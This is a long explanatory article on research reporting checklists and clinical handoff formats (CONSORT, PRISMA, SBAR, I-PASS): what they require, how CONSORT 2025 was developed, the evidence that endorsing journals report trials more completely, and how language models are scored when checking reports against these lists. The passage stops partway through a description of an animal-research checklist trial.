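# Reporting checklists and structured handoff formats as completeness standards, and their use for checking AI outputs

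## What is a fixed inclusion criterion, and what do CONSORT, PRISMA, SBAR and I-PASS ask for?

A reporting checklist lists the information that a research report should contain. A structured handoff format is a short series of headings that a doctor or nurse works through when passing a patient, or a problem with a patient, to a colleague. CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, dates from 1996. PRISMA is a checklist for systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. SBAR and I-PASS are handoff formats named with acronyms of their headings. All four are based on the idea that people who know the field can decide in advance what a document must contain, instead of working it out for each one. People have recently applied this idea to language models, the AI systems that read and produce text. These models now write summaries and handoffs, and He,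 Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, tested whether they can check a trial report against CONSORT.

### Omissions and standards

Whether something is missing from a document depends on what ought to be in it. A trial report can leave out the colour of the clinic's walls and still be complete. Randolph Clarke makes the same point about actions in his book *Omissions*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a person omits to do something only if some "norm, standard, or ideal" calls for it, as a promise does.

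*Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) starts with an example in which Mary agrees to water Sam's plant while he is away for the weekend, but doesn't, and the plant dies. George Bush did not water it either, and it would have lived if he had, yet people blame Mary's failure and ignore his. In one of the paper's experiments, participants read about a machine that broke down for lack of oil, which Janet was supposed to add. When the story made Kate the backup, 92% of 37 participants agreed that her not adding oil caused the breakdown, compared with 21% of 28 when it gave her no such duty. These samples are small and the question was about causes, not documents, but the oil was missing in both versions and only what was expected of Kate differed.

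An omission in a document is missing content that a standard requires. The rule that specifies the required content is the inclusion criterion, and it is fixed if someone set it before the case came up. People usually write such a rule as a template, a fixed list of items or headings that a document must cover, where each entry counts as one item.

A template gives a checker a finite list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the report say who was blinded?" and "Does it give the dates of recruitment?" If two checkers disagree, they can at least find the item on which they disagree. Without a template, a checker asked "Is anything important missing?" has to imagine everything the document might have contained. That task has no natural stopping point, and two checkers will imagine different things.

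Some items do not apply to every study. CONSORT's item on blinding, meaning how the investigators kept people from knowing who received which treatment, begins with "if blinded". If everyone in a trial knew the treatments, the item is not applicable, and the report can leave it out. An item that does apply is required, and leaving it out counts as "not reported". The two are easy to confuse. If a report doesn't mention changes to the trial after it began, for example, the reader cannot tell whether there were none or the authors left them out. He and colleagues count this as a reporting failure. One PRISMA item avoids this ambiguity by having authors either give a registration number or state that they did not register the review.

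### Present, adequate, true, important

An item that passes a check may still be badly stated, false or irrelevant. Suppose a report of a painkiller trial contains the words "this was a double-blind trial". CONSORT's item on blinding asks who did not know the treatment assignments, and gives patients, care providers, outcome assessors and data analysts as examples. The report mentions blinding but does not describe it adequately, because the reader has to guess which two of these four groups were blinded.

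Naming the patients and the nurses would make the sentence adequate, but it could still be untrue. If the drug had a bitter taste and the dummy pill did not, the patients knew which one they were taking, and nothing in the report would reveal that. How much blinding matters is a separate question. It matters a great deal in this trial because patients' ratings of their own pain depend heavily on what they believe they have swallowed. It would matter much less in a trial that counted deaths, although the item applies there in the same way.

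A template directly checks whether an item is present. CONSORT's form for authors has a column headed "Reported on page no.", and PRISMA's has one for the location of each item, so these entries show only where a statement is.

Adequacy is partly testable, because some items list the details that count. The CONSORT item on outcomes, for example, covers what the investigators measured, in what form they analysed it, how they aggregated it and at what time point, and a checker can confirm that each is present. Other items require judgement. The treatment must be described with "sufficient details to allow replication", for instance, and someone who knows the treatment has to decide what is sufficient. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) leaves less to judgement by including an expanded checklist that divides each item into bullet points.

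A template cannot show whether a document's contents are true or important. Checking truth requires something besides the document, such as the trial's protocol or the patient's chart, and a list written before a case existed cannot specify what is important in that case. In the companion *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) write that CONSORT does not prescribe correct methods and that readers must evaluate the investigators' decisions for themselves. For example, item 19 asks whether the staff who enrolled patients and the staff who assigned them to treatments had access to the random allocation sequence. An author who reports that both groups had access has fully satisfied the item while disclosing a serious flaw in the trial.

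Published figures do not always separate these properties. He and colleagues use the label "Non-Compliant" both for items that authors left out and for items that they reported inadequately, so their results on "missing" items include both kinds.

### CONSORT and PRISMA

CONSORT covers randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. The 2025 version, which the developers settled through a survey and an expert meeting, has 30 items. Some of these have lettered parts, which makes 42 lines to check, and half of the lines fall under Methods. There the authors describe, among other things:

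- who could take part, and what each group received;
- the outcomes, and how the investigators defined and assessed harms;
- how they arrived at the number of participants;
- how they generated the random sequence and concealed it from the people enrolling patients;
- how the analysis dealt with missing data.

CONSORT's 2025 update added an open science section that groups registration, access to the protocol, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest. The results section covers losses of participants, the treatment as staff actually delivered it, an effect estimate with its precision for each outcome, and all harms. A flow diagram accompanies the checklist and tracks participants from enrolment through allocation and follow-up to analysis. Readers can subtract the numbers in successive boxes to check for unexplained losses.

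Hopewell and colleagues call the list a minimum and tell authors that it should not deter them from adding what they think important. They also allow items to appear anywhere in the article, so a checker has to search the whole text before declaring one absent.

PRISMA 2020 has 27 items in seven sections, set out over 42 lines. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) is aimed mainly at reviews of health interventions. A systematic review depends on its search and selection of studies, and the items reflect this. Authors report the full search strategy for every database, the date of each search, how many people screened each record and whether they worked independently. They also cite studies that looked eligible but were excluded, and give the reason. Six lines cover the methods for combining results. Other items cover bias from unpublished results and the certainty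 of the evidence. PRISMA also includes a flow diagram, which runs from the records found to the studies included, and a separate list of 12 items for abstracts. Like CONSORT, PRISMA is not a tool for grading how well the research was done.

### SBAR and I-PASS

SBAR is a format for messages that somebody must act on, often given by telephone. *Tool: SBAR*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes its four steps. Under Situation, the speaker gives their name, identifies the patient and states the current problem. Background covers the relevant history, symptoms and test results. Assessment is what the speaker thinks is wrong. Recommendation (or Request) is what the speaker wants done and by when, and the speaker repeats the answer back to confirm it. The American Hospital Association's *TeamSTEPPS Pocket Guide* (2024) illustrates this with a nurse's call about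 a man two days after a hip operation. He has severe pain, a fever of 102°F and a red, weeping incision. The nurse suspects an infection, wants the doctor to come, and proposes blood tests in the meantime.

I-PASS is for passing on the care of a patient at a change of shift or a transfer. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2012), in *I-pass, a mnemonic to standardize verbal handoffs*, introduced it, and AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* lists the content of the five headings:

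- Illness severity: stable, unstable, or a "watcher", a patient who might get worse.
- Patient summary: a summary statement, the events that led to admission, the course of treatment so far, the ongoing assessment and the plan.
- Action list: what there is to do, by when, and who will do it.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning: what is going on and what to do if particular things happen.
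- Synthesis by receiver: the person taking over summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the key tasks.

SBAR and I-PASS are shorter than the research checklists and are also used differently. An author usually checks a draft against CONSORT line by line and, if item 21c is missing, adds a sentence. A speaker uses SBAR or I-PASS while speaking, as a prompt for what to say next, and there may be no text to check afterwards. PRISMA also works as a prompt when authors consult it early in the writing, as Page and colleagues advise.

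The two kinds of template also differ in how specific they are. A CONSORT item usually names a particular piece of information, whereas a handoff heading names a category, so a speaker can put something under the heading and still leave out what matters. For *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) had three senior doctors agree on the essential content of handoffs for eight simulated patients, then sorted that content by I-PASS heading. 72% of it fell under patient summary and 2% under illness severity. Checking only that a patient summary is present therefore covers very little of what the doctors wanted in it.

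SBAR is looser still, because AHRQ recommends that each team pick the parts it needs and use them in whatever order suits. SBAR is therefore a fixed inclusion criterion only where a hospital has decided which parts are compulsory.

The experts' lists in the Geneva study were also inclusion criteria, written separately for each patient. Thirty physicians, nearly all without training in handoffs, conveyed on average 51.9% of what was on the lists, and 37.2% of what they said was on them. Huber and colleagues caution that expert opinion varies, so another panel might have produced different figures. For four of the eight patients the experts listed nothing about severity, and for three of them nothing about contingencies. I-PASS has headings for both for every patient, so the experts' own model handoffs are incomplete by its standard, though a physician who left out the same items would have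 omitted nothing by the experts' standard.

### What the receiver can catch

Under the last heading of I-PASS, the receiver restates the handoff. Speakers are poor judges of what they have left out because they already know it. The receiver is better placed to notice a gap, since restating a task requires knowing when it is due and who is responsible for it. If the speaker left out either fact, the receiver notices and asks.

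Amy Starmer, who led the main I-PASS study, says in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Amy J. Starmer, MD, MPH* (2016) that staff resisted the synthesis step at first but came to value it, and that it often prompts questions and clarifications that would not otherwise have come up. This is an insider's account, not a measurement. Her study did find fewer medical errors, but after a whole programme of training, observation and feedback that included the synthesis. People in other high-risk work make similar checks. *Resident-led Implementation of a Standardized Handoff System*, a paper on patients leaving neurosurgery, cites observations of 16 shift handoffs at NASA, where 8 of 75 questions, such as "Do you know that for sure?", served to detect errors or confirm understanding.

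People receiving a handoff do not seem to summarise it unprompted. All 30 of the Geneva physicians asked questions when they took over their patients, but only one summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient.

The receiver also has the disadvantage of not knowing the patient. They can notice a task without a time or an inconsistent account, but an omitted fact is much harder to notice when the handoff seems complete without it.

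### An invented night handoff

In this invented case, Mrs Lindqvist, 79, is in hospital with pneumonia and takes a blood thinner. At seven in the morning she slipped in the bathroom and hit her head. The day doctor stopped the blood thinner and ordered a head scan to check for bleeding. At eleven she refused the scan. In the afternoon she told a nurse that she would have it if somebody phoned her daughter first. Nobody has phoned yet. At eight in the evening the day doctor hands over to the night doctor.

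| Format | Heading | What the doctors say |
|---|---|---|
| SBAR | Situation | "Day doctor, ward 6. Mrs Lindqvist, 79, hit her head this morning and has a mild headache." |
| SBAR | Background | "Third day of treatment for pneumonia. Blood thinner stopped after the fall. Head scan ordered, not done." |
| SBAR | Assessment | "She is alert and her examination is normal. A slow bleed is possible." |
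| SBAR | Recommendation | "Please examine her at ten and at two, and scan her at once if she gets worse." |
| I-PASS | Illness severity | "Watcher." |
| I-PASS | Patient summary | "79, pneumonia, improving on antibiotics. Fell this morning on a blood thinner, now stopped. Alert, mild headache, scan not done." |
| I-PASS | Action list | "You examine her at ten and at two." |
| I-PASS | Situation awareness and contingency | "She could be bleeding slowly. If she is drowsy, confused or vomiting, get an urgent scan and call the neurosurgeon." |
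| I-PASS | Synthesis by receiver | "A watcher after a head injury. I examine her at ten and two, and scan her if she changes." |

Every heading has a sensible entry, so a checker using either template would report no omissions. At two in the morning Mrs Lindqvist vomits. The night doctor orders the scan and she refuses it. The notes show that she also refused it the previous morning, so the night doctor takes this for her settled wish, although one telephone call would have changed her answer.

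Her condition for accepting the scan is off-template content, meaning information that matters in the case at hand but that no item requires. It would have fitted under Background, the patient summary or the contingency plan, and a thoughtful doctor might well have put it there. But no heading requires the doctor to record what would change a patient's mind, and each of those headings counts as filled without it. A hospital could add an item on refused tests, which would catch this case, but the next case would probably involve some other information that the template doesn't cover.

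With some luck, the synthesis could have exposed the missing information. A night doctor who repeated "Scan not done" might have asked why, and would then have learned about the refusal and perhaps about the daughter. In the table, the night doctor restates the tasks correctly but doesn't mention the scan. If the day doctor had said only "keep an eye on her", the synthesis would have worked much more reliably, because the night doctor would have had to ask how often. But the action list already covers that gap.

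### Scoring a checker

When a person or a language model checks documents against a template, the results are counts of items, and studies often use the same few measures. Suppose a set of trial reports should contain 100 required items, and experts have established that 80 are present and 20 are missing. A checker flags 15 items as missing and is right about 12 of them.

The missing-item detection rate is the share of truly missing items that the checker flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The other three flags are false alarms, items that are present but that the checker flags as missing. The F1 score combines two shares. Recall is the same thing as the detection rate, 0.60. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 12 of 15, or 0.80. The formula is

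F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.96 / 1.40, or 0.69. The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays low if either share is low.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives it, the formula is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement to expect by chance. The checker and the experts agree on 12 missing items and 77 present ones, so Po is 0.89. For Pe, imagine the checker scattering its 15 flags at random. Both sides would call an item missing 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of the time and present 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the time, 71% together. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.62. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

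Two useless checkers show why plain accuracy will not do.

| Checker | Correct answers | Detection rate | False alarms | F1 (missing) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 15 items, 12 rightly | 89% | 60% | 3 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Flags nothing | 80% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 20% | 100% | 80 | 0.33 | 0 |

The checker that flags nothing is right four times out of five, simply because most items are present. Real data have the same lopsided shape. In the study by He and colleagues, the experts judged 69.7% of 5,550 items compliant, so a program that answered "compliant" every time would have scored 69.7%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 80.6%, with a kappa of 0.28. (The two figures cannot come from one pooled table, which would give a kappa of at least 0.36. Presumably the study averaged kappa over items or articles.)

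Papers also differ in which answer they treat as positive. Some treat "reported" as positive, so their specificity is the missing-item detection rate. The F1 score also depends on this choice. For the same 100 answers, the checker in the example has an F1 score of 0.69 if "missing" is positive and 0.93 if "reported" is positive.

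## How is it decided what a checklist must contain?

In the scoring example, experts had already decided which items the reports needed. The CONSORT developers have decided this for trial reports four times, in 1996, 2001, 2010 and 2025, and they have published a description of how they did it in 2025.

### The making of CONSORT 2025

In January 2020 the CONSORT developers joined the group behind SPIRIT, a related checklist for trial protocols, the plans investigators write before a trial starts. They began by collecting criticism of the existing checklists. Nejstgaard, Boutron and colleagues (2023), in *A scoping review identifies multiple comments suggesting modifications to SPIRIT 2013*, searched 2,320 documents and found 114 comments on the two checklists. Of these, 46 were requests for a new item, 37 were requests to change an existing one, and none were requests to remove one. The rest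 described difficulties or strengths.

The developers also built a database of research on CONSORT and on bias in trials. According to *Methods used to develop the SPIRIT 2024 and CONSORT 2024 Statements*, by Tunn, Boutron and colleagues, the review of comments yielded 83 suggestions, and other sources, such as related checklists and personal communications, yielded 85 more. The developers reduced these 168 suggestions to 33 proposed changes, 28 of them to CONSORT.

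The developers put the proposals to a Delphi survey, a method in which people vote separately and anonymously over several rounds. They invited 463 people, of whom 317 answered the first round and 290 the third. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed with including each item, and their comments led to two more proposals. Of the 35 proposals, 14 reached 80% agreement, the threshold the developers had set beforehand.

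In March 2023, 30 invited experts discussed the survey results online for two days. They accepted 11 of the 14 proposals that had reached the threshold, and backed 4 of the 21 that had not. Where they disagreed, they held anonymous polls, which were advisory and had no pass mark. The developers' executive group then worked out the wording in Oxford and revised it after further feedback from the experts.

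Hopewell and colleagues count seven additions to CONSORT, some of which take up more than one line:

- where readers can get the trial's data and statistical code;
- the authors' conflicts of interest;
- how patients or the public took part in planning and running the trial;
- which hospitals and staff were eligible to give the treatment;
- how the investigators defined and assessed harms;
- whom each analysis included, and how it dealt with missing data;
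- how staff actually delivered the treatment, and what other care patients received.

The developers also rewrote three items, which cover access to the analysis plan, changes during the trial and the numbers behind each result. They deleted only one item, on whether the findings apply to other patients and settings, though the item on limitations mentions this topic. Some of the new material came from extensions, which are supplementary checklists for particular kinds of trial or information. The first two additions went into the new open science section.

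### Evidence of bias

Some items are on the list because research has linked the feature they cover to misleading results. The standard example is allocation concealment, which means hiding the next treatment in the random sequence from the person enrolling patients. Suppose the treatment assignments are kept in sealed envelopes, and a doctor who believes in a new drug can hold the next envelope up to a lamp and see that it contains the placebo. If the next patient is fairly healthy, the doctor might delay enrolling them until a drug envelope comes up. The drug group then fills with healthier people, and the drug looks better than it is even though the sequence was random. Assigning treatments through a central telephone service prevents this, and opaque envelopes can too if staff handle them properly. In one trial that Hopewell and colleagues quote as an example of good reporting, the researchers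 lined the envelopes with foil and filmed them to check that they were still sealed.

Researchers test whether such precautions matter with meta-epidemiological studies, which compare the results of many trials with and without a given safeguard. According to Hopewell and colleagues, trials with inadequate or unclear concealment gave larger estimates of treatment effects than trials that reported adequate concealment. The comparison is not randomised, so the poorly concealed trials may have had other weaknesses too. Protocols also show that some investigators in the "unclear" group concealed the sequence properly but did not report it. A reader who finds nothing about concealment therefore has reason to be suspicious, but cannot tell whether the trial lacked it or the report left it out, which one sentence in the report would have made clear.

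The evidence on blinding is less consistent. Some studies find exaggerated effects in trials without blinding, and others find no exaggeration, but Hopewell and colleagues keep the item for all trials.

Evidence for including an item can also come from studies of reporting itself. In a review of 164 cardiovascular trials, 71% gave inadequate information about the other treatments patients received alongside the one being tested, and the trials with poor reporting had larger estimated effects on average. Unequal use of other treatments could produce this pattern, but so could general sloppiness. The association is a good reason to ask for the information, though it doesn't show that supplying it would have changed the estimates.

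### What readers need

Many items are included to help readers apply or find a study, and have nothing to do with bias. A doctor with an 85-year-old patient needs to know whether a trial accepted people over 75, even though entry criteria cannot distort the comparison between groups, because investigators apply them before randomising anyone. The dates of a trial matter because routine care changes. The word "randomised" belongs in the title partly so that indexers will classify the report correctly and others can find it.

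Here experts judge what to include, so the contents depend on who the experts are. Most of the 317 survey participants were specialists in research methods (198 were statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists), while 58 were clinicians and 17 were patient representatives, with some people in more than one group. Patients might have had other priorities. The comments that Nejstgaard and colleagues collected included a request for more emphasis on patients' first-hand impressions of adverse symptoms, as opposed to the clinician's. The new checklist line on harms covers how investigators assessed them, but doesn't specifically require the patient's account.

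Experts can also decide to drop an item. The 2001 version of CONSORT covered the risk that people in a trial would discover who was getting which treatment, and the 2010 version did not. Six comments asked unsuccessfully for the list to include something on this. One difficulty is that investigators learn little from asking participants to guess their treatment, because people whose pain has disappeared tend to guess that they got the real drug, even if the blinding was perfect.

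Yet the explanatory document still includes an instruction to report the risk of unblinding. A checker who works only from the 42 lines would therefore pass a report that omits this risk, while one who also uses the explanatory document would fault it. Both could say they are "using CONSORT 2025" while applying different criteria for what a report must include.

Other research checklists are made in much the same way. The developers of PRISMA 2020 reviewed existing guidance, ran a survey and held a meeting. *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*, which accompanies a CONSORT extension for trials of social and psychological treatments, describes how the extension was developed through systematic reviews, a Delphi survey and a meeting of 31 people.

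A doctor must be able to remember a handoff format such as I-PASS while talking, so its designers cannot add a heading every time somebody notices a gap. They also have less evidence of what gets left out, because most spoken handoffs leave no record, whereas researchers can count what is missing from several hundred published trial reports. These differences help explain why CONSORT keeps growing and I-PASS has five broad headings.

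### What earlier lists did not ask for

CONSORT grew out of two separate 1994 proposals for better trial reports. *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025) traces how the checklist has changed since then.

| Version | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The first list fits on half a page and mostly concerns methods and results. |
| 2001 | The developers publish an explanation of the items and call trial registration desirable. |
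| 2010 | Registration becomes an item. The risk of unblinding disappears from the list. |
| 2025 | Data sharing, assessment of harms, delivery of treatment and other items arrive. |

A report could omit any of the added items and still satisfy the earlier list, but not every addition corrects an oversight. Nobody could have asked authors in 1996 for a registration number, because the registries did not exist. Journals were still printed on paper, with little room for supplements, and for many trials the article was the only public record.

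That excuse does not apply to harms, because treatments already had side effects in 1996. The developers published an extension on harms in 2004, but they did not add an item on how investigators assess harms to the main list until 2025. For those two decades, authors who consulted only the main list found no instruction to explain how harms were assessed.

Some items in the main list came from its extensions. The 2025 developers drew on the extensions for harms and outcomes because their contents apply to every trial, and on the one for non-drug treatments because it applies to many. The non-drug extension covers treatments such as surgery and physiotherapy, where the skill of the person giving the treatment can change the result. In a review of 135 trials, 71% found better outcomes in hospitals that treated more patients. There is little reason to include items about the provider's skill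 in a list designed for trials of pills, because a tablet works the same no matter who gives it.

Most extensions stay separate, including those for trials that randomise whole groups, trials on a single patient and abstracts. A recent one is *Reporting of dog-assisted intervention trials*. Its developers started from CONSORT 2010, then compared their items with CONSORT 2025 and found that none needed changing.

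### A compliant report that hides a harm

A hypothetical trial of a sleeping pill has 200 people in each group. The investigators never ask about side effects and record only what participants mention at monthly visits. Nine people on the pill and six on the placebo mention dizziness. One person on the pill falls and breaks a hip.

The 2010 list required authors to report "important harms", so these authors could mention the broken hip and leave out dizziness as unimportant. They did not have to say that nobody had asked about dizziness. A reader would see one fracture among 200 people and might put it down to bad luck. If the investigators had handed out a monthly questionnaire, perhaps 50 people on the pill would have reported dizziness, and the fall that caused the fracture would have looked less like bad luck.

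Under the 2025 list, the same authors must describe how they assessed harms and report all of them for each group. The reader now learns that there were nine cases of dizziness in one group and six in the other, and that participants volunteered this information, so the true numbers are probably higher. A reporting item cannot show how much higher, because the investigators never collected the data. It may still help the next trial, since investigators who know they will have to describe their method have a reason to choose a better one.

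Real reports have gaps of this kind. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 184 drug trials in four leading journals. In 28% of the trials, the authors gave no details of how the investigators collected data on harms, and in 89% they did not say who decided whether a harm was due to the drug. When other researchers reanalysed the individual patient data from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, they found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. The new item would not necessarily have exposed these harms, since a reader cannot tell from a list of harms that some are missing.

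The new item on delivery of treatment is a less clear-cut case. An earlier wording of the item on treatments already covered how and when they "were actually administered", but in the same line as the plan, so authors could easily describe only the plan. The 2025 list puts delivery in a separate item under Results, where a checker can mark it as missing.

### When silence counts as an omission

Investigators sometimes change a trial after it has started, and they may have good reasons, such as slow recruitment or new findings from elsewhere. It is more worrying if they change the primary outcome, the one they named in advance as most important, after seeing which results look favourable. CONSORT therefore calls for trial reports to include important changes and the reasons for them. Readers will naturally assume that a trial had no such changes if its report doesn't mention any.

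Readers cannot safely assume that a trial's outcomes stayed the same because its report mentions no changes. Hopewell and colleagues describe a comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, in which 62% had at least one primary outcome that the investigators had changed, introduced or omitted. In another 48 trials, funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the primary outcomes differed in 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change. Overall, about 82 of the 150 trials (55%) had a changed primary outcome, so assuming no changes would have been wrong for most of them.

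Requiring authors to write "we made no changes" when nothing changed removes the ambiguity of silence and adds only one sentence to the paper. It also means that an author who wants to hide a switched outcome has to make a false statement, which anyone with the protocol can disprove, instead of leaving the switch out and later claiming to have forgotten to mention it.

The explanatory document for CONSORT 2025 applies this rule to several items:

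- If no patients or members of the public helped with the trial, authors should say so and give the reason.
- If they put no restrictions on the random sequence, such as blocks that keep the groups equal in size, they should state that too.
- They should always state who was blinded, even in a trial where blinding was impossible.
- They should report any harm that they looked for systematically, even if it never occurred.
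- If they ran many analyses without allowing for the greater risk of chance findings, they should admit it.

The item on changes does not belong on this list. Under its explanation, authors should report all major changes but need not state that there were none. When He and colleagues treat silence on changes as a reporting failure, they apply a stricter rule than CONSORT's. The record of those 150 trials supports their rule, but authors can follow the item's wording exactly and still fail the check.

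An item's wording can determine whether authors may leave it unanswered. In the 2010 version, the item on who was blinded included the phrase "if done", and Nejstgaard and colleagues collected a comment asking the developers to delete it. The phrase let authors skip the item if their trial was unblinded, so readers could not tell whether a report that skipped it described an unblinded trial or one whose authors had forgotten to mention the blinding. The 2025 version drops the phrase, so the item now applies to every trial. Other items still contain similar conditions. For example, authors must explain why a trial ended or stopped only "if relevant", so a checker who finds no explanation may not know whether one was required. Language models also confuse "not reported" with "not applicable".

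### The cost of adding items

People who comment on CONSORT push for a longer checklist. Nejstgaard and colleagues point out that these commenters may have a special interest in one topic, which may not be essential for every trial. The developers resisted much of this pressure, accepting 15 changes from 168 suggestions, but the checklist still grew. According to Mayo-Wilson, the detailed version of the 2025 checklist is 12 pages long, and there are 32 extensions. Several extensions apply to most trials, so authors are typically told to consult four or five documents. Editors were already complaining in 2015, when there were ten extensions.

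Mayo-Wilson, who helped write three of these extensions, doubts that authors can fit everything into an article of a few thousand words. CONSORT 2025 does not specify which items belong in the main text and which can go in a supplement, so readers may not know where to look. Some items still require the checker to judge what is sufficient, so Mayo-Wilson also wants objective criteria for each item. This is partly so that software, including AI, can help with writing and reviewing.

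Authors faced with a longer list will plausibly comply with less of it, but Mayo-Wilson offers no measurements of this. Even if authors are equally careful with both lists, fewer reports will be complete on the longer one. If they report each required item with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, 36% of reports will be complete on a list of 20 items and only 12% on a list of 42.

The choice of new items can also lower average compliance. More than half of the proposed changes in the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues came directly from empirical studies, most of which had examined what trial reports contained. Developers thus tend to add items that authors often leave out. For instance, where journals do not require a statement on patient and public involvement, only an estimated 0–5% of trial reports describe any. When CONSORT added this item, average compliance fell even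 though no report had become worse. A fair comparison over time has to use the same items throughout.

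## Have reporting checklists made research reports more complete?

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) counts more than 600 journals that endorse CONSORT. A journal endorses the checklist if it supports it in an editorial, recommends or requires it in the instructions to authors, or asks authors to submit a completed copy with their manuscript. None of these requires the journal to compare the copy with the paper. For that reason, *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals’ endorsement* (Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues, 2014) separates endorsement from implementation, which is the steps a journal takes to make sure authors report the items. Researchers have mostly studied endorsement because they can look it up in a journal's instructions, whereas editors rarely publish what they do with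 the checklists they receive.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT and journals that don't

Turner and colleagues summarise their review for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health research. They found 50 evaluations, in which researchers checked a total of 16,604 trial reports against the 1996 or 2001 version of CONSORT. The review has 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 list, four questions about who was blinded, and a total score. For each item, the reviewers calculated the share of reports that covered it adequately in journals that endorsed CONSORT, and divided that by the share in other journals. This ratio is called a relative risk, and a figure above 1 means that a larger share of reports in the endorsing journals covered the item adequately.

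Reports in endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of the 27 outcomes. Five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level: the first four in this table and the total score, which was about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher.

| Item | Relative risk (99% confidence interval) | Evaluations | Trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 1.81 (1.25 to 2.61) | 16 | 2,396 |
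| How the investigators set the sample size | 1.61 (1.13 to 2.29) | 11 | 1,843 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 (1.38 to 1.84) | 14 | 2,231 |
| Rationale in the introduction | 1.07 (1.01 to 1.14) | 5 | 513 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05) | 6 | 638 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 (0.56 to 1.62) | 6 | 683 |

Even with a relative risk of 1.81, more than half of the reports in endorsing journals may still leave out allocation concealment. This would happen if 25% of reports in other journals described it, because the share in endorsing journals would then be 45%. The ratio also has little room to rise for items that most authors report anyway. If 90% of reports in other journals described the treatments adequately, it could not go above about 1.11. This may partly explain why the gains are concentrated in the technical details of randomisation and sample size.

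The evidence is also stronger for some rows than for others. Results were fairly consistent across evaluations for the random sequence but varied widely for concealment and sample size. The small gain for introductions was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers excluded evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement.

Eleven evaluations compared the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT. This removes differences between journals, but reporting may have been improving everywhere in the meantime. The data are also limited, because the typical evaluation covered three items and 15 of the 27 outcomes had fewer than five evaluations each. Stevens and colleagues found that reports became more complete for some items. A third comparison looked at reports from before and after CONSORT's publication. Across all three comparisons, 69 of the 81 analyses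 favoured CONSORT.

The nearly unanimous results are not independent, because the same reports supply data for many of the outcomes. A journal with careful authors will therefore do well on most of them at once, and endorsing journals may well have more careful authors. A journal that takes trouble over its instructions may also employ statistical reviewers and reject more badly written papers. None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so none could rule out these explanations, and Turner and colleagues rate the validity of many of the evaluations as low or unclear. Three of the paper's five authors disclose that they led the development of CONSORT. Even so, the five conclude only that endorsement may help, and that reporting is still inadequate in endorsing journals.

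### Other guidelines, and the trend over time

Stevens and colleagues asked the same question about 101 other reporting guidelines and found very little data. Researchers had evaluated only nine of them in a way that allowed a comparison by endorsement, and had usable numbers for only seven. Almost none of the differences on individual items was statistically significant. PRISMA did slightly better. Total scores were significantly higher in endorsing journals than in others, though not higher after endorsement than before it. The typical comparison between journals used about 85 papers, so these results give little support either to the claim that endorsement does nothing or to the policy of the hundreds of journals that recommend such guidelines, and Stevens and colleagues point out that nobody could bring a new drug to market on evidence like this.

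Researchers can also look for an effect by following reporting over time. Cochrane reviewers rate up to seven features of each trial, such as allocation concealment and blinding, as having a low, high or unclear risk of bias. "Unclear" usually means the report gives too little information to judge. Rademaker, Ramakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of the CONSORT statement*, collected 6,471 such ratings for 989 trials from Cochrane reviews published in late 2016. Overall, 39% of the ratings were "unclear", as were 61% of those for allocation concealment.

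For trials published in 2010 or later, the odds of an "unclear" rating were 31% lower than for trials from 1995 or earlier. The odds fell by 68% for the random sequence and by 36% for concealment. But trials from 1996 to 2009, the first 14 years of CONSORT, showed no significant improvement across all seven features together. Perhaps authors took that long to adopt the list. However, trial registration, training and journal policies were changing in the same period, and Rademaker and colleagues had no comparison group unaffected by CONSORT.

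Newer before-and-after studies show that reporting has clearly improved on some items, but like the earlier ones, they cannot show how much of the improvement is due to the checklist. *The Impact on Systematic Reviews of Risk of Bias Assessment Changes* (2026) found that conference abstracts from after 2008, when CONSORT's guidance for abstracts came out, had about 1.6 times the odds of a "low" rather than an "unclear" risk-of-bias rating on most features. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (2024), which covers trials of inulin-type fructans, a kind of dietary fibre, reports significant improvement after CONSORT on 15 of 36 items.

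### Asking authors and reviewers to use a list

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a checklist from the habits of the people who choose to use it. These trials randomly select which manuscripts, rather than which patients, receive the intervention.

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), known as IICARus, tested the simplest measure, a request for a completed checklist. It used ARRIVE, a checklist for reports of animal experiments. The researchers and the journal PLOS ONE randomised 1,689 manuscripts. For half of them, the journal emailed the authors to say that they had to complete the checklist and give the page on which they addressed each item. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. Assessors who did not know which group each manuscript was in then scored the 672 manuscripts that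 the journal accepted.

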